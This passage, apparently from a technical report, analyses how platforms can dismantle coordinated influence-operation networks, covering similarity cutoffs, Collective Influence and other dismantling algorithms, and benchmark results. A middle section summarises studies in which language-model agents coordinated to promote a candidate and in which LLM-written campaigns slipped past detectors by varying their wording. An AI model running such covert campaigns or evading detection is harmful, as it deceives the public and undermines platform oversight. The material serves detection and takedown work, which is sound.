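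| Drop links below | Links left | Largest component | Removals needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19,900 | 200 | 180 |
| 0.7 | 2,080 | 200 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1,900 | 20 | 0 |

The accounts behave identically in all three rows. At 0.7, the helper appears to hold the network together, and it would be true to report that removing one account out of 200 breaks it up. That claim is false at 0.5, and at 0.8 there is no connected network to break up.

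Real data can behave similarly. When Pote and colleagues linked accounts that had any similarity on any signal, every campaign's network contained at least 60% of all possible links. For a separate network based on the apps that accounts used, they raised the similarity cutoff until the network broke apart, then raised it further. That left 1,747 accounts in 91 groups, the largest with 260 members, or just under 15% of the total. If a takedown aimed to reduce the largest group to 15% of accounts, this network would have met the target before any accounts were removed.

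Elmas and colleagues found 11 separate groups of accounts in posts about the Israel-Hamas war. However, they kept only the top one in 100,000 similarity scores, which excluded every link based on hashtags, URLs or images. A looser cutoff might have joined some of the groups, so the lack of a central hub may be partly due to the cutoff.

Some networks fragment less under a cutoff. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) kept only the most central 0.5%, 1% and 2% of accounts in turn, and each time the remaining accounts formed a single connected component, though this cutoff applied to accounts rather than links.

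Researchers often pick cutoffs for reasons unrelated to dismantling a network. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) used a text similarity cutoff of 0.7, in line with earlier work. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) compared several cutoffs and kept the one that gave the most coherent and interpretable groups. Choosing a cutoff this way is reasonable when looking for suspects, but it favors networks that have already separated into neat clusters.

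A fixed cutoff also treats busy and quiet accounts alike. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) estimated how similar two accounts would be if they picked items at random, given how active they were and how popular each item was. For hashtags in a Cuban operation, the typical chance similarity rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 for accounts with 500. Two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74, but chance would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time for the quieter pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier one.

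Keeping the links that are unlikely to arise by chance is a better rule than keeping those above 0.7, particularly for AI agents that post all day. It still requires choosing a probability cutoff, so an analyst recommending a small takedown set should compute it at several cutoffs and report how much its size and membership change.

### What language models do to the traces

Evidence from observed operations is thin. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2024) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. The accounts formed a dense cluster, interacted with one another, promoted similar hashtags and often linked to the same websites. The group therefore left many links to map, even though the paper reports that Botometer, which scores accounts one at a time and was trained before ChatGPT's release, rated its members as human-like. But this is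 a single botnet from 2023, and more careful operations may not leave such an obvious cluster.

The rest of the evidence involves simulated accounts. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined real Reddit users and bots run by language models in one dataset, and found that detectors that worked on older bot datasets did worse on it. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports that detectors that used the network of contacts reached 72.7% accuracy on BotSim data.

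Those tests are meant to identify bots. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) studied the links that form among bots. They simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten were told to promote a candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In one setting, the ten knew only their goal. In another, they also knew their teammates. In a third, they held a private discussion every five rounds to agree on a strategy. The researchers ran each setting three times, for 50 rounds each time.

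| Among the ten operation agents | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links present | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Share of their reposts that went to each other | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Similarity in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The similarity in what ordinary agents reposted was 0.11 throughout. Agents that knew who was on their team coordinated nearly as much as agents that planned together, and even those that knew only the goal mostly reposted one another. A platform can't stop this coordination by blocking communication between the agents, because a shared instruction is enough to produce it.

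The resulting networks would also be hard to dismantle. Ten agents can have 90 links if each direction counts separately, so a share of 0.89 means about 80 links are present and 10 are missing. At most five pairs can then lack a link in both directions. Four agents with no links among them would need six such pairs, so a platform would have to remove at least seven of the ten agents to ensure that no two remaining agents are linked.

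That calculation counts a single comment or repost as a link, and a stricter rule would leave fewer links in the network. We also can't infer much about hundreds of real agents from ten simulated ones. Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, compared simulated networks of this kind with data on real bots and people, and found differences in structure and language.

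Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, got closer to real conditions by adding invented campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. To these they added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 fictional channels, with every post written by a language model and nothing published on Telegram itself. The channels mixed campaign messages with ten ordinary posts a day. Five detectors then linked channels that behaved alike and scored each channel by its strongest links. The results for four of them, on the same scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect, were:

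| What counts as a link | Campaigns that left this trace clearly | Campaigns that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same URL | Perfect | No better than guessing |
| Posting at the same moments | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning, in any wording | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

Similarity of meaning performed best, even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The lower scores in its row come from campaigns that posted their message once a day instead of four times. In those cases, an analyst checking the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign, even though the scores still look decent.

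The same campaign can appear as a complete graph or as a graph with no links, depending on how its posts are worded. If ten channels post one text at the same moment, a network based on identical text has all 45 possible links. If each channel words the message differently, the network has no links, and a dismantling algorithm would report that the removal target had already been met.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated version of Telegram. The same language model wrote the posts of the campaign and of 100 ordinary channels, while 20 official and state-media channels kept their real messages. Every detector failed, and the one based on meaning scored only 0.57 to 0.61. The ordinary simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones did, so the campaign did not stand out. Using one model for both the campaign and the ordinary channels makes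 this an extreme case. But if many real users begin to write with the same few models, links based on meaning may become less informative on real platforms too.

Combining signals is the obvious response. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, build a separate network for each type of action, such as reposts, hashtags, mentions and URLs, then search all of them together for groups. Instead of a fixed time limit, they let the evidence fade. Each time two accounts use the same item, the link between them gains

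e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1),

where Δt is the time between the two uses, n is the number of accounts that used the item, and β sets how quickly the evidence fades. Suppose β is such that the evidence halves every ten minutes. If five accounts used a hashtag, two of them posting it ten minutes apart gain 0.5/4 = 0.125. If 1,001 accounts used it, they gain only 0.0005.

On 26 datasets of real operations, this method had the best average rank of 20 methods on a measure that rewards large groups made up mostly of operation accounts. When Iannucci and colleagues averaged across all six of their measures, it came second to a simpler method that looked only at synchronized mentions. The datasets come from Twitter operations that predate ChatGPT, so the method's success with AI-run accounts can only be inferred.

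Iannucci and colleagues choose the setting β for each type of action to separate groups as clearly as possible. This helps investigators find clusters, but it may also produce networks with few links between groups, in which a small dismantling set is easier to find.

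## How Collective Influence picks accounts to remove

Once an analyst has settled on a map of the links, an algorithm can search it for a dismantling set. One of the best-known is Collective Influence (CI), which Morone and Makse (2015) derived in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation* from a theory of when very large networks fall apart. CI is simple enough to run by hand on a few dozen accounts. The theory explains why CI counts more than an account's own links, and on which networks it is likely to work.

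### Why the accounts have to work as a set

Suppose two groups of 50 accounts, each densely linked internally, are connected only through two bridge accounts, each linked to both groups. Removing one bridge shrinks the largest component only from 102 accounts to 101, because the other bridge still joins the groups. Removing both cuts it to 50.

If the two bridges instead form a chain, with one linked to the first group, the other linked to the second, and the two linked to each other, removing either bridge cuts the largest component to 51, and removing both cuts it only to 50. An analyst who scored each bridge by the effect of removing it alone would dismiss a valuable pair in the earlier case and waste a removal in this one.

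Ranking accounts by degree has the same weakness. The best-connected accounts in a social network often link to one another, so removing the top ten may break up only one region and leave the others intact.

Recounting every account's links after each removal helps, but the count still leaves out the network beyond an account's immediate neighbors. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) points out that this can miss nodes with few links but a strategic place in the network's core. The connector in the 13-account network is one such node.

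### Counting walks that never turn back

Physicists call the largest component of a very large network a giant component if it contains a substantial share of all accounts, such as 40%, rather than practically none. Optimal percolation is the problem of finding the smallest share of accounts whose removal leaves no giant component. There is no usable formula for the size of the giant component after an arbitrary set of removals, so Morone and Makse worked with a number they could calculate, the largest eigenvalue of the network's non-backtracking matrix.

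This matrix records which steps can follow which on a walk through the network. Each link counts as two steps, one in each direction, and the matrix has a row and a column for every step. The entry for a pair of steps is 1 if the second starts where the first ends and does not go straight back, and 0 otherwise. If A links to B and B links to C, a walk from A to B can continue to C but cannot return directly to A. Removing B sets the entries for all walks through B to 0.

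The ban on turning back keeps hubs from inflating the count of walks. Without it, a walker could move back and forth between a hub and its followers indefinitely, adding a huge number of walks that reach no new accounts.

The largest eigenvalue, λ, is roughly the factor by which the number of walks grows with each extra step. In a large random network where every account has three links, a walker who arrives at an account has two ways onward, so λ is 2. If half of the accounts are removed at random, on average only one of those two ways remains, so λ falls to 1 and the giant component disappears.

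To see why the boundary is 1, consider what it takes for an account to belong to the giant component. At least one of its neighbors must belong to it by some route that doesn't pass through the account itself. Morone and Makse write this as

ν(i→j) = nᵢ × [1 − ∏ (1 − ν(h→i))].

Here ν(i→j) is the probability that account i belongs to the giant component when account j is absent. The number nᵢ is 1 if i is still in the network and 0 if the platform has removed it. The product runs over every neighbor h of i except j.

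Setting every ν to zero always solves the equation, and this solution describes a network with no giant component. But it may be unstable. Suppose we give every ν a tiny value, such as 0.001, and recalculate. Tiny probabilities from different neighbors add up, so each round multiplies them by about λ. If λ is 2, they grow to 0.002, then 0.004, and level off at a substantial value, which means a giant component exists. If λ is 0.5, they shrink toward zero, and there is no giant component.

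Choosing accounts carefully brings λ down to 1 with far fewer removals than choosing at random. In the three-link network, random removal takes half of the accounts, while the best set contains only a quarter. Mathematicians had established this minimum by 2002. Morone, Min and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Influence Algorithm to find influencers via optimal percolation*, also reached a quarter with a slower version of CI that uses the whole network.

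Lowering λ means breaking loops. In a network with no loops, λ is 0, because every walk that cannot turn back eventually reaches a dead end. A connected network with exactly one loop has a λ of 1, because a walk can go around the loop forever but has only one route to follow. Additional loops raise λ above 1. Morone and Makse illustrate this with a six-account network in which three accounts form a triangle and each of the three has one other account attached. Removing an attached account leaves λ at 1, but removing a corner of the triangle lowers it to 0.

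*Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* (2026) builds on this connection by using CI to help select a feedback vertex set, a set of nodes whose removal breaks every loop.

A network with no loops can still be in one piece. This matters a great deal in a network of a few dozen accounts, but hardly at all in a network of millions, where removing a negligible share of a loop-free component's accounts is enough to cut it into small pieces.

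### The locally tree-like assumption

The equation for ν treats an account's neighbors as independent of one another, which is reasonable if they connect to the rest of the network by separate routes but wrong if they also link to each other. The theory therefore assumes that the network is locally tree-like, meaning that following links outward from an account for a few steps will almost never lead to the same account by two routes. Large random networks with few links per account meet this condition because nearly all of their loops are long.

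Real social networks have many short loops, since two friends of the same person often know each other. Morone and Makse expect their results to hold for such networks "provided the density of loops is not excessively large", but they give no threshold.

Some operations may well exceed it. In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, the simulated agents that knew their teammates linked to one another so densely that almost any three formed a triangle. The extreme case is the earlier shared-URL network, where all 200 accounts are linked to one another, so CI gives them all the same score at a distance of one step and zero at any greater distance.

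### The score and the procedure

Calculating λ for every possible set of removals would take far too long. CI instead estimates the growth in long walks from shorter ones, and this estimate is a sum with one term for each account. An account's term is its CI score:

CI(i, L) = (kᵢ − 1) × Σ (kⱼ − 1),

where kᵢ is the degree of account i, L is a distance that the analyst chooses, and the sum runs over every account j whose shortest path to i is exactly L steps long.

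The score counts the routes that join account i to each account j at distance L and extend one step beyond both. A path between the two accounts can continue past j in kⱼ − 1 ways and past i in kᵢ − 1 ways, so each pair contributes (kᵢ − 1)(kⱼ − 1) routes.

An account with a single link always scores zero, since kᵢ − 1 is zero. If each automated commenter in a "Mother-Child" network linked only to its own main account, CI would score them all zero, however much they posted.

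At L = 0, the only account in the sum is i itself, so the score is (kᵢ − 1)², which gives the same ranking as degree. A larger L makes the score depend on accounts farther from i. On random networks of 100,000 nodes, Morone and Makse found that L = 3 worked practically as well as 4 or 5. If L is set so high that no two accounts are that far apart, every score is zero.

The procedure has five steps:

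1. Score every account.
2. Remove the account with the highest score, along with its links.
3. Rescore the accounts within L + 1 steps of it, since no other scores can have changed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network has fallen apart.
5. Reinsert the accounts that turn out not to be needed.

Rescoring makes the choice collective, because each removal depends on all the earlier ones. But the algorithm is still greedy. It takes the highest-scoring account at each step without planning ahead, so it can't guarantee the smallest set.

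Reinsertion corrects some of the resulting mistakes. For each removed account, the algorithm counts how many components the account would connect if restored. It restores the account with the lowest count, recounts and repeats. A platform would stop when restoring any other account would push the largest component above the removal target. The platform would have to check this itself, because the original rule ignores component size. Under that rule, the algorithm restores an account that would connect two components of 400 accounts each before one that would connect three isolated accounts.

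Reinsertion also addresses a gap in the theory, which covers only the complete collapse of the giant component. While a giant component still exists, λ does not determine its size, so there is no special justification for stopping CI partway, for example when the largest component reaches 10%. Morone and Makse therefore remove accounts until the giant component is gone, then work backward by reinserting accounts.

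Working backward assumes that the best sets for slightly different targets contain mostly the same accounts. Morone and Makse consider it "highly plausible" that a small change in the target can instead require a very different set. They keep the assumption because it makes the method fast and the results are good.

### A worked example with 34 accounts

A larger version of the 13-account network has three hubs with 10 followers each. The followers are also operation accounts and have no other links. A relay replaces the connector and links to all three hubs. The network has 34 accounts and 33 links. Each hub has 11 links, the relay has 3 and each follower has 1.

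At L = 1, the scores are:

- Relay: (3 − 1) × (10 + 10 + 10) = 60
- Each hub: (11 − 1) × (2 + 10 × 0) = 20
- Each follower: (1 − 1) × 10 = 0

The relay scores three times as much as a hub, with about a quarter as many links. If only one account is removed, the relay is the right choice. Removing it leaves a largest component of 11 accounts (32%), made up of one hub and its 10 followers. Removing a hub instead leaves 23 accounts (68%) connected: the relay, the other two hubs and their 20 followers.

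Now suppose the platform sets a removal target of 10%, so that no component may have more than 3 accounts. The minimal dismantling set is then the three hubs. Sparing any hub would mean removing at least 8 of its followers instead. CI gets there by a roundabout route:

| Step | Action | Reason | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the relay | Highest score, 60 | 11 |
| 2 | Remove the first hub | All scores are 0, so highest degree | 11 |
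| 3 | Remove the second hub | Same | 11 |
| 4 | Remove the third hub | Same | 1 |
| 5 | Restore the relay | It would join no components | 1 |

Once the relay is removed, a hub's only neighbors are followers with one link each, so its score is 9 × 0 = 0. All 33 remaining accounts now score 0, so the software needs another way to choose between them. Choosing the account with the highest degree works well here, whereas a random choice would usually pick a follower, because 30 of the 33 are followers.

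After step 4, the algorithm has removed four accounts, one more than necessary. Reinsertion fixes this by restoring the relay, which can return without connecting any accounts because all its neighbors have been removed. Restoring a hub would connect its 10 followers and create a component of at least 11 accounts, so the hubs stay removed. The final removal set is the three hubs.

The result of the first step depends on L:

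| L | Relay's score | Each hub's score | First account removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | A hub |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | The relay |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | A hub |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | Undecided |

At L = 2, only the other two hubs count toward a hub's score, and the algorithm never removes the relay. Ranking by degree (L = 0) also selects the three hubs first. So the more elaborate score does better when the platform can remove only one account, but plain degree does just as well when the target is 10%. An analyst should try several values of L and keep the smallest set that meets the target.

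The 34-account network is a tree, so its λ is 0 before the platform removes any accounts. By the theory's standard it has already collapsed, although every account can still reach every other. The example therefore shows how the score works but gives no evidence about whether λ predicts the collapse of a large network.

It also exposes a problem with a common shortcut. To avoid measuring the largest component after every removal, Morone, Min and colleagues estimate λ from the scores and stop when the estimate reaches 1. The estimate is

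[(sum of all CI scores) / (2 × original number of links)]^(1/(L + 1)).

For the 34 accounts at L = 1, this is √(120/66), or about 1.35. Removing the relay takes it to 0, and the algorithm would stop there, leaving three components of 11 accounts each. The shortcut suits huge networks where the aim is total collapse. A platform with a specific target should measure the components directly.

### What the 2015 tests found

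Morone and Makse first tested CI on random networks of 200,000 nodes with an average of 3.5 links per node. Random removal destroys the giant component only after about 71% of the nodes are gone. They estimated that the smallest set whose removal would destroy it contains about 19% of the nodes, and CI came close to this. Removing the same share using the best of the simpler rankings left a giant component containing 50% to 60% of the network.

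The test most relevant to platforms used Twitter. From about 16 million tweets posted in January and February 2011, Morone and Makse linked users who had mentioned or retweeted each other, which gave them 469,013 users and 913,457 links. They ran CI with L = 5 and compared it with four other rankings:

- degree, counted once at the start
- degree, recounted after each removal
- PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages
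- k-core, which ranks users by how deep they sit in the densely linked center of the network

By the time CI had destroyed the giant component, the other four methods still left 30% to 70% of the network connected. They had to remove at least 50% more users than CI did to destroy it. *Influencer identification in dynamical complex systems* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that CI needed to remove 4.6% of the users, or roughly 21,600 people, to bring the largest component below 1,000, and that a later algorithm needed to remove only 3.4%.

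When CI finished, about 26% of the users that the simple degree ranking had removed were not in CI's set. By the time the degree ranking finished, the share had risen to 48%. Morone and Makse call these users "fake influencers", a term unrelated to fake accounts. Removing them was not necessarily a mistake, because the comparison treats CI's set as correct and nobody knows the true minimal set.

The largest test used phone records from Mexico. Morone and Makse linked people who had called each other at least three times within three months, producing a network of about 14.3 million people with an average of 3.5 links each. In a simulated vaccination campaign, CI fragmented the network by vaccinating about 500,000 fewer people than recounted degree, a reduction of roughly 35%. With the same number of vaccinations as CI, recounted degree still left about 4 million people connected.

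In both real networks, CI's sets included many "weak nodes", which have few links but are surrounded by hubs, often at several distances. The relay in the 34-account network is a small example. A degree ranking places such nodes below hubs on the edge of the network, whose many neighbors have no other links. In an influence operation, a weak node might be a quiet account that connects several loud ones. It might also be a journalist who replies to all of them, and the score does not distinguish the two.

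These are impressive results, but both real networks had fewer than four links per person, which suits the theory. Teng, Pei and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Influence of Multiple Spreaders Evaluated by Tracing Real Information Flow*, ran CI on four networks with more links, and the sets it needed were often anything but small:

| Network | People | Average links | Share CI removed to fragment it |
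|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users discussing Donald Trump, 2016 | 29,463 | 9.7 | 6% |
| Physicists who wrote papers together | 190,161 | 16.4 | 20% |
| Facebook friends in New Orleans | 45,459 | 31.0 | 45% |
| LiveJournal bloggers | 290,362 | 136.3 | 46% |

On the last two networks, a platform would have had to remove almost half of the users. Better algorithms might reduce those shares somewhat, but any algorithm has to cut the many alternative routes in a dense network. In the 2011 Twitter network, the star-shaped clusters created by repost data may also have kept CI's set small.

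None of these networks was an influence operation. They consisted mainly of ordinary people, and the tests measured only whether the network stayed connected.

### Whether the same accounts are the best spreaders

Morone and Makse's title refers to influence because they claim that the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks up a network is also the smallest set from which a message can reach all of it. If so, a platform that removed that set from an operation's network would also remove the operation's best spreaders.

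The equivalence is exact for one spreading rule, in which a person passes on a message once all but one of their neighbors have done so. Someone with 11 neighbors waits for 10 of them. Under this rule, the conditions for a message to reach everyone have the same form as the equation for ν, so the same calculation solves both problems.

Few people decide what to share in this way. Under a literal reading of the rule, someone with one contact waits for zero others, so they pass the message on without receiving it from anyone. In the 34-account network, all 30 followers would start posting on their own, which would activate the hubs and then the relay. The message would reach every account without any initial spreaders. This agrees with the theory, in which a tree has already collapsed, but it doesn't describe how posts spread on social media.

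The theory also applies when one active neighbor is always enough to activate a node, as with a disease that every contact transmits. The dismantling set then contains the best people to vaccinate, not the best people to start an outbreak. If each contact transmits the disease with probability w below 1, vaccination only has to bring λ down to 1/w.

The equivalence does not hold for rules in between, such as sharing a post after three friends have shared it. Under those rules, spreading can jump from almost nobody to a large share of the network, which the theory of λ does not cover. *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (Pei, Morone and Makse, 2018) describes a modified version of CI for such cases. It favors accounts that can set off chains of people who each need one more active neighbor to join in.

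Morone and Makse acknowledge that the equivalence doesn't generally hold for models in which each contact has some chance of passing a message on, but they still expected CI's choices to be close to optimal. Radicchi and Castellano's comparison of superblockers and superspreaders contradicts that expectation.

They also found that the best spreaders change with the chance of transmission. The best sets at the critical value, where large cascades first become possible, were similar to those at half that value but very different from those at twice that value. A post that people rarely share and one that they share eagerly can therefore have different best spreaders on the same network, so no method that uses only the links can identify both.

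Teng and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion using records of real behavior. They wanted to know how far information would travel if a chosen set of people all sent it at once. This almost never happens in real data, so they built "virtual" cascades from how often users had passed on each other's messages. If a user had passed on 20 of a friend's 100 messages, the friend's influence on that user was 0.2. They multiplied these fractions along each path, up to a fixed number of steps. When several spreaders could reach the same person, they counted only the strongest influence, and then averaged over the whole network.

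On all four networks in the table above, the people CI selected had more influence than sets of the same size chosen by degree, recounted degree, PageRank or k-core. The advantage was clearest for small sets, and for the physicists and Facebook users, whose records contained the most instances of sharing. On Twitter, the user CI ranked first was also the most retweeted, so simply counting retweets would have found the same person.

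The two studies measured different things. Teng and colleagues based each link's strength on behavior and compared CI only with general-purpose rankings, not with an algorithm designed to find the best spreaders. Their measure also counted only the strongest influence on each person, which favors sets whose members are spread out, as CI's tend to be. Morone and Makse were two of the paper's four authors, so an independent replication would be valuable.

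For a takedown, the negative result deserves more weight, because it covers far more networks and shows that CI can fail under a simple, widely used model of sharing. CI's output is best read as a list of accounts that keep the mapped network connected. A platform that wants to reduce reach has better evidence in its own logs, which record who saw each post and which account it came from.

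## Other dismantling algorithms and how they perform on very large graphs

Several algorithms published in 2016 found smaller dismantling sets than Collective Influence (CI). Most exploit the fact that loops increase the number of accounts that must be removed to break up a network. If a network of N accounts has no loops, a platform can leave every component with at most C accounts by removing at most N/(C + 1) of them. For a million accounts and components of up to 1,000, that is at most 999 removals.

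### Breaking the loops first

In *Network dismantling* (2016), Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues used this fact to build a three-stage algorithm called Min-Sum. It removes a small set of accounts that together touch every loop, cuts up the remaining loop-free pieces (trees), and then restores any accounts it didn't need to remove.

Loop-breaking is the hard stage. To check whether a set of removals breaks every loop, an analyst can repeatedly strip away accounts with at most one remaining link until no such accounts remain. If any other accounts are left, they form the network's 2-core, and the network still has loops.

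Min-Sum turns this check into a rule about neighbors. It gives each account a time, which is 0 if the platform removes the account and otherwise the round in which the account is stripped. An account can be stripped once all but one of its neighbors have gone, so a stripped account's time is one more than the second-highest time among its neighbors.

The algorithm then passes numbers along the links. For each possible time, these numbers give the fewest removals needed on one side of a link. After many rounds, Min-Sum adds up the numbers arriving at each account and removes the account if time 0 requires the fewest removals. The calculation is exact on a tree and approximate on a network with loops.

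To cut the remaining trees, Min-Sum takes the largest one and removes the account that makes the largest remaining piece as small as possible. Every tree has at least one account whose removal leaves no piece larger than half the tree. The last stage restores removed accounts one at a time, choosing whichever would end up in the smallest component, for as long as the network still meets the target. Unlike CI's original reinsertion rule, this one is based on component size.

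On a random graph of 78,125 nodes with an average of 3.5 links each, Min-Sum reduced the largest component to 1,000 nodes by removing 17.8% of the graph's nodes, compared with 20.6% for CI. Braunstein and colleagues calculated that the minimum is about 17.5%, so other algorithms could improve only slightly on Min-Sum on such graphs. Min-Sum also removed fewer nodes than the minimum of about 19% that Morone and Makse had estimated.

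On the 2011 Twitter network, Min-Sum removed 3.4% of users and CI removed 5.6%. Much of that gap came from the reinsertion step. When Braunstein and colleagues added theirs to CI, its removal set shrank by 32%, to roughly 3.8% of users. Pei and colleagues reported 4.6% for CI, between those two CI figures, so they may have used a different reinsertion rule.

Braunstein and colleagues also ran Min-Sum 1,000 times on the same random graph, changing only how it broke ties. The resulting sets differed in size by at most 40 nodes, but two typical sets shared only 82% of their nodes. Dismantling the graph by removing the nodes that appeared most often across the 1,000 sets took 20.1% of the nodes, compared with Min-Sum's usual 17.8%. So a platform shouldn't expect to find one definitive list of crucial accounts, and combining the accounts that appear most often across many good lists can produce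 a worse one.

The same study weakens the case for the "weak nodes" that Morone and Makse emphasized. On a random graph with six links per node, Min-Sum's loop-breaking set typically included about 460 nodes with four or fewer links. When the researchers barred the algorithm from removing these nodes, the set grew by about 50 nodes, or 0.2%. An account with few links that connects several well-connected accounts may be a good choice for removal, but on these graphs another choice was almost always just as good.

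Belief-propagation decimation (BPD), which Mugisha and Zhou applied to dismantling in 2016, also passes numbers along links, in this case probabilities. It uses them to estimate how likely each account is to belong to a small loop-breaking set. It removes the most likely accounts, recalculates and repeats, then cuts the trees and reinserts accounts much as Min-Sum does. The theory simplifies the problem by letting each component keep one loop, which a single removal can break.

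### CoreHD, step by step

CoreHD, also from 2016, needs no messages or probabilities. "HD" stands for high degree, and the method has five steps:

1. Set aside every account with at most one link, and repeat until each remaining account has at least two links to the others. These accounts are the 2-core.
2. Remove the account with the most links inside the 2-core.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the 2-core is empty. The accounts set aside in step 1 are still part of the network.
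4. In the largest remaining tree, remove the account whose loss leaves the smallest largest piece. Repeat until every component meets the target.
5. Restore removed accounts one at a time, starting with the one that would end up in the smallest component, for as long as the target still holds.

Suppose the three hubs in the earlier 34-account network also link to one another, and the platform wants no component with more than 3 accounts. CoreHD might proceed as follows:

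| Step | Action | Largest component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set aside the 30 followers, leaving the relay and three hubs with three links each | 34 |
| 2 | Remove the relay, picked at random from the four-way tie | 33 |
| 2 | Remove the first hub, which empties the 2-core | 22 |
| 4 | Remove the second hub | 11 |
| 4 | Remove the third hub | 1 |
| 5 | Restore the relay, since all its neighbors are gone | 1 |

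The tie-break was unlucky, but reinsertion repaired the damage, and the final set is the three hubs.

CoreHD counts links only inside the 2-core, which changes how it treats a "Mother-Child" network. A main account with 1,000 commenters, none of which has any other links, ranks high by degree. But if only one link joins that account to everyone else, it lies outside the 2-core, and CoreHD does not remove it while loops remain. Once the loops are gone, CoreHD removes the account in step 4 if the component is still too large.

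Breaking every loop in a dense group can remove more accounts than necessary. If 20 accounts all link to one another, a loop-breaking method has to remove 18 of them, even when the target allows a component of 20. Reinsertion must then bring all 18 back.

*Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling* shows that breaking every loop in a network with N accounts and M links, where no account has more than Δ links, requires removing more than (M − N)/(Δ − 1) accounts. For 1,000 accounts with exactly 20 links each, that means at least 474. In the paper's tests, the loop-breaking sets contained 14% to 16% of the nodes in sparse random graphs but 43% to 61% in two denser contact networks. The simulated agents that knew their teammates linked to nearly all of them, so these methods would work poorly against a real operation of that kind.

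### Adding accounts back, and learning from examples

Explosive immunization, which Clusella and colleagues proposed in 2016, starts with all accounts removed and adds them back one at a time. It favors accounts whose return joins only small components, which delays the formation of a large one. When the largest component reaches the target size, the accounts not yet added back make up the dismantling set.

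Generalized network dismantling (GND) was designed for cases where some accounts take more resources to remove than others. It divides the network into two parts with few links between them, removes enough accounts to eliminate those links, and repeats the process on the remaining pieces.

Learned methods replace the hand-designed score with a neural network trained on smaller examples. GDM is trained on small synthetic networks for which a brute-force search has found the best removals, and it scores every account in a new network in one pass. FINDER learns by trial and error on synthetic graphs. It picks accounts one at a time, basing each choice on what is left of the network. MIND also learns by trial and error, but its training rewards keeping the largest component small throughout the dismantling, and it works without hand-chosen measures such as degree.

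A further method, LLM4CN, has a language model write and revise short scoring programs, then keeps the ones that dismantle the network best.

A learned method may do badly on a network unlike its training examples, and an analyst has no reliable way to tell beforehand how similar the two are. None of the training sets described above consists of influence operations.

### What the largest comparison found

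*NETBREAKER* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 methods, 12 of them learned, on 185 networks ranging from 14 nodes to 1.69 million. The removal target was 10%. The table gives median results for some of the methods. Trajectory area, explained below, measures how much of the network stays connected during removal, and lower is better.

| Method | Share of nodes removed | Trajectory area | Networks completed |
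|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.773 | 0.397 | 100% |
| Degree, recounted | 0.161 | 0.089 | 100% |
| CI | 0.137 | 0.079 | 95% |
| Explosive immunization | 0.119 | 0.065 | 99.5% |
| Min-Sum | 0.109 | 0.083 | 97% |
| CoreHD | 0.107 | 0.082 | 100% |
| BPD | 0.107 | 0.077 | 98% |
| Betweenness, recounted | 0.103 | 0.054 | 67% |
| GDM | 0.161 | 0.095 | 92% |
| GDM with reinsertion | 0.122 | 0.082 | 90% |
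| FINDER | 0.153 | 0.092 | 100% |
| MIND | 0.147 | 0.086 | 85% |

If a 1,000-account operation behaved like the median network, dismantling it would require removing 773 accounts chosen at random, 161 chosen by recounted degree, 137 by CI or 107 by CoreHD. Most of the reduction comes from using any sensible targeting method instead of random removal.

The medians cover only the runs that finished, which makes methods that fail on hard networks look better. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated "failure-aware" ranks. On each network, they ranked the methods by the share of nodes removed and placed any that failed behind those that finished. They averaged these ranks over the 185 networks. BPD came first with an average rank of 4.45, followed by CoreHD at 4.83, Min-Sum at 4.97 and explosive immunization at 7.41.

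This correction matters for methods such as recounted betweenness, which has the lowest median in the table but completed only 124 networks, none with more than 100,000 nodes. An account's betweenness reflects how many of the shortest paths between other accounts run through it. On networks with fewer than 10,000 nodes, the method ranked slightly ahead of BPD. Many reported operations are in that range, including the Israeli network of 1,263 accounts and Pages that Meta reported, so recounted betweenness may be the best method for them even though it is slow.

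#### Why the target and trajectory measures disagree

The share of nodes removed measures only how many removals it takes to reach the target. Trajectory area is the sum of the largest component's share of the original network after each removal, divided by the number of nodes.

Suppose two methods dismantle a network of 100 accounts. The first needs 10 removals, but the remaining accounts stay connected until the tenth, which cuts the largest component from 91 accounts to 10. The second needs 12 removals, which shrink the largest component by an average of 7.5 accounts each. The first method reaches the target with fewer removals, but the second has the smaller area, about 0.06 compared with 0.09, because it shrinks the largest component earlier.

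Like the first method, CoreHD, BPD and Min-Sum spend most of their removals breaking loops, which leaves the network connected until a few late removals split it. In the median CoreHD run, the largest single drop was 18% of the network, compared with 5% for CI. When the algorithms were ranked by trajectory area, explosive immunization came first and CI second, while BPD fell to third and CoreHD dropped out of the top five.

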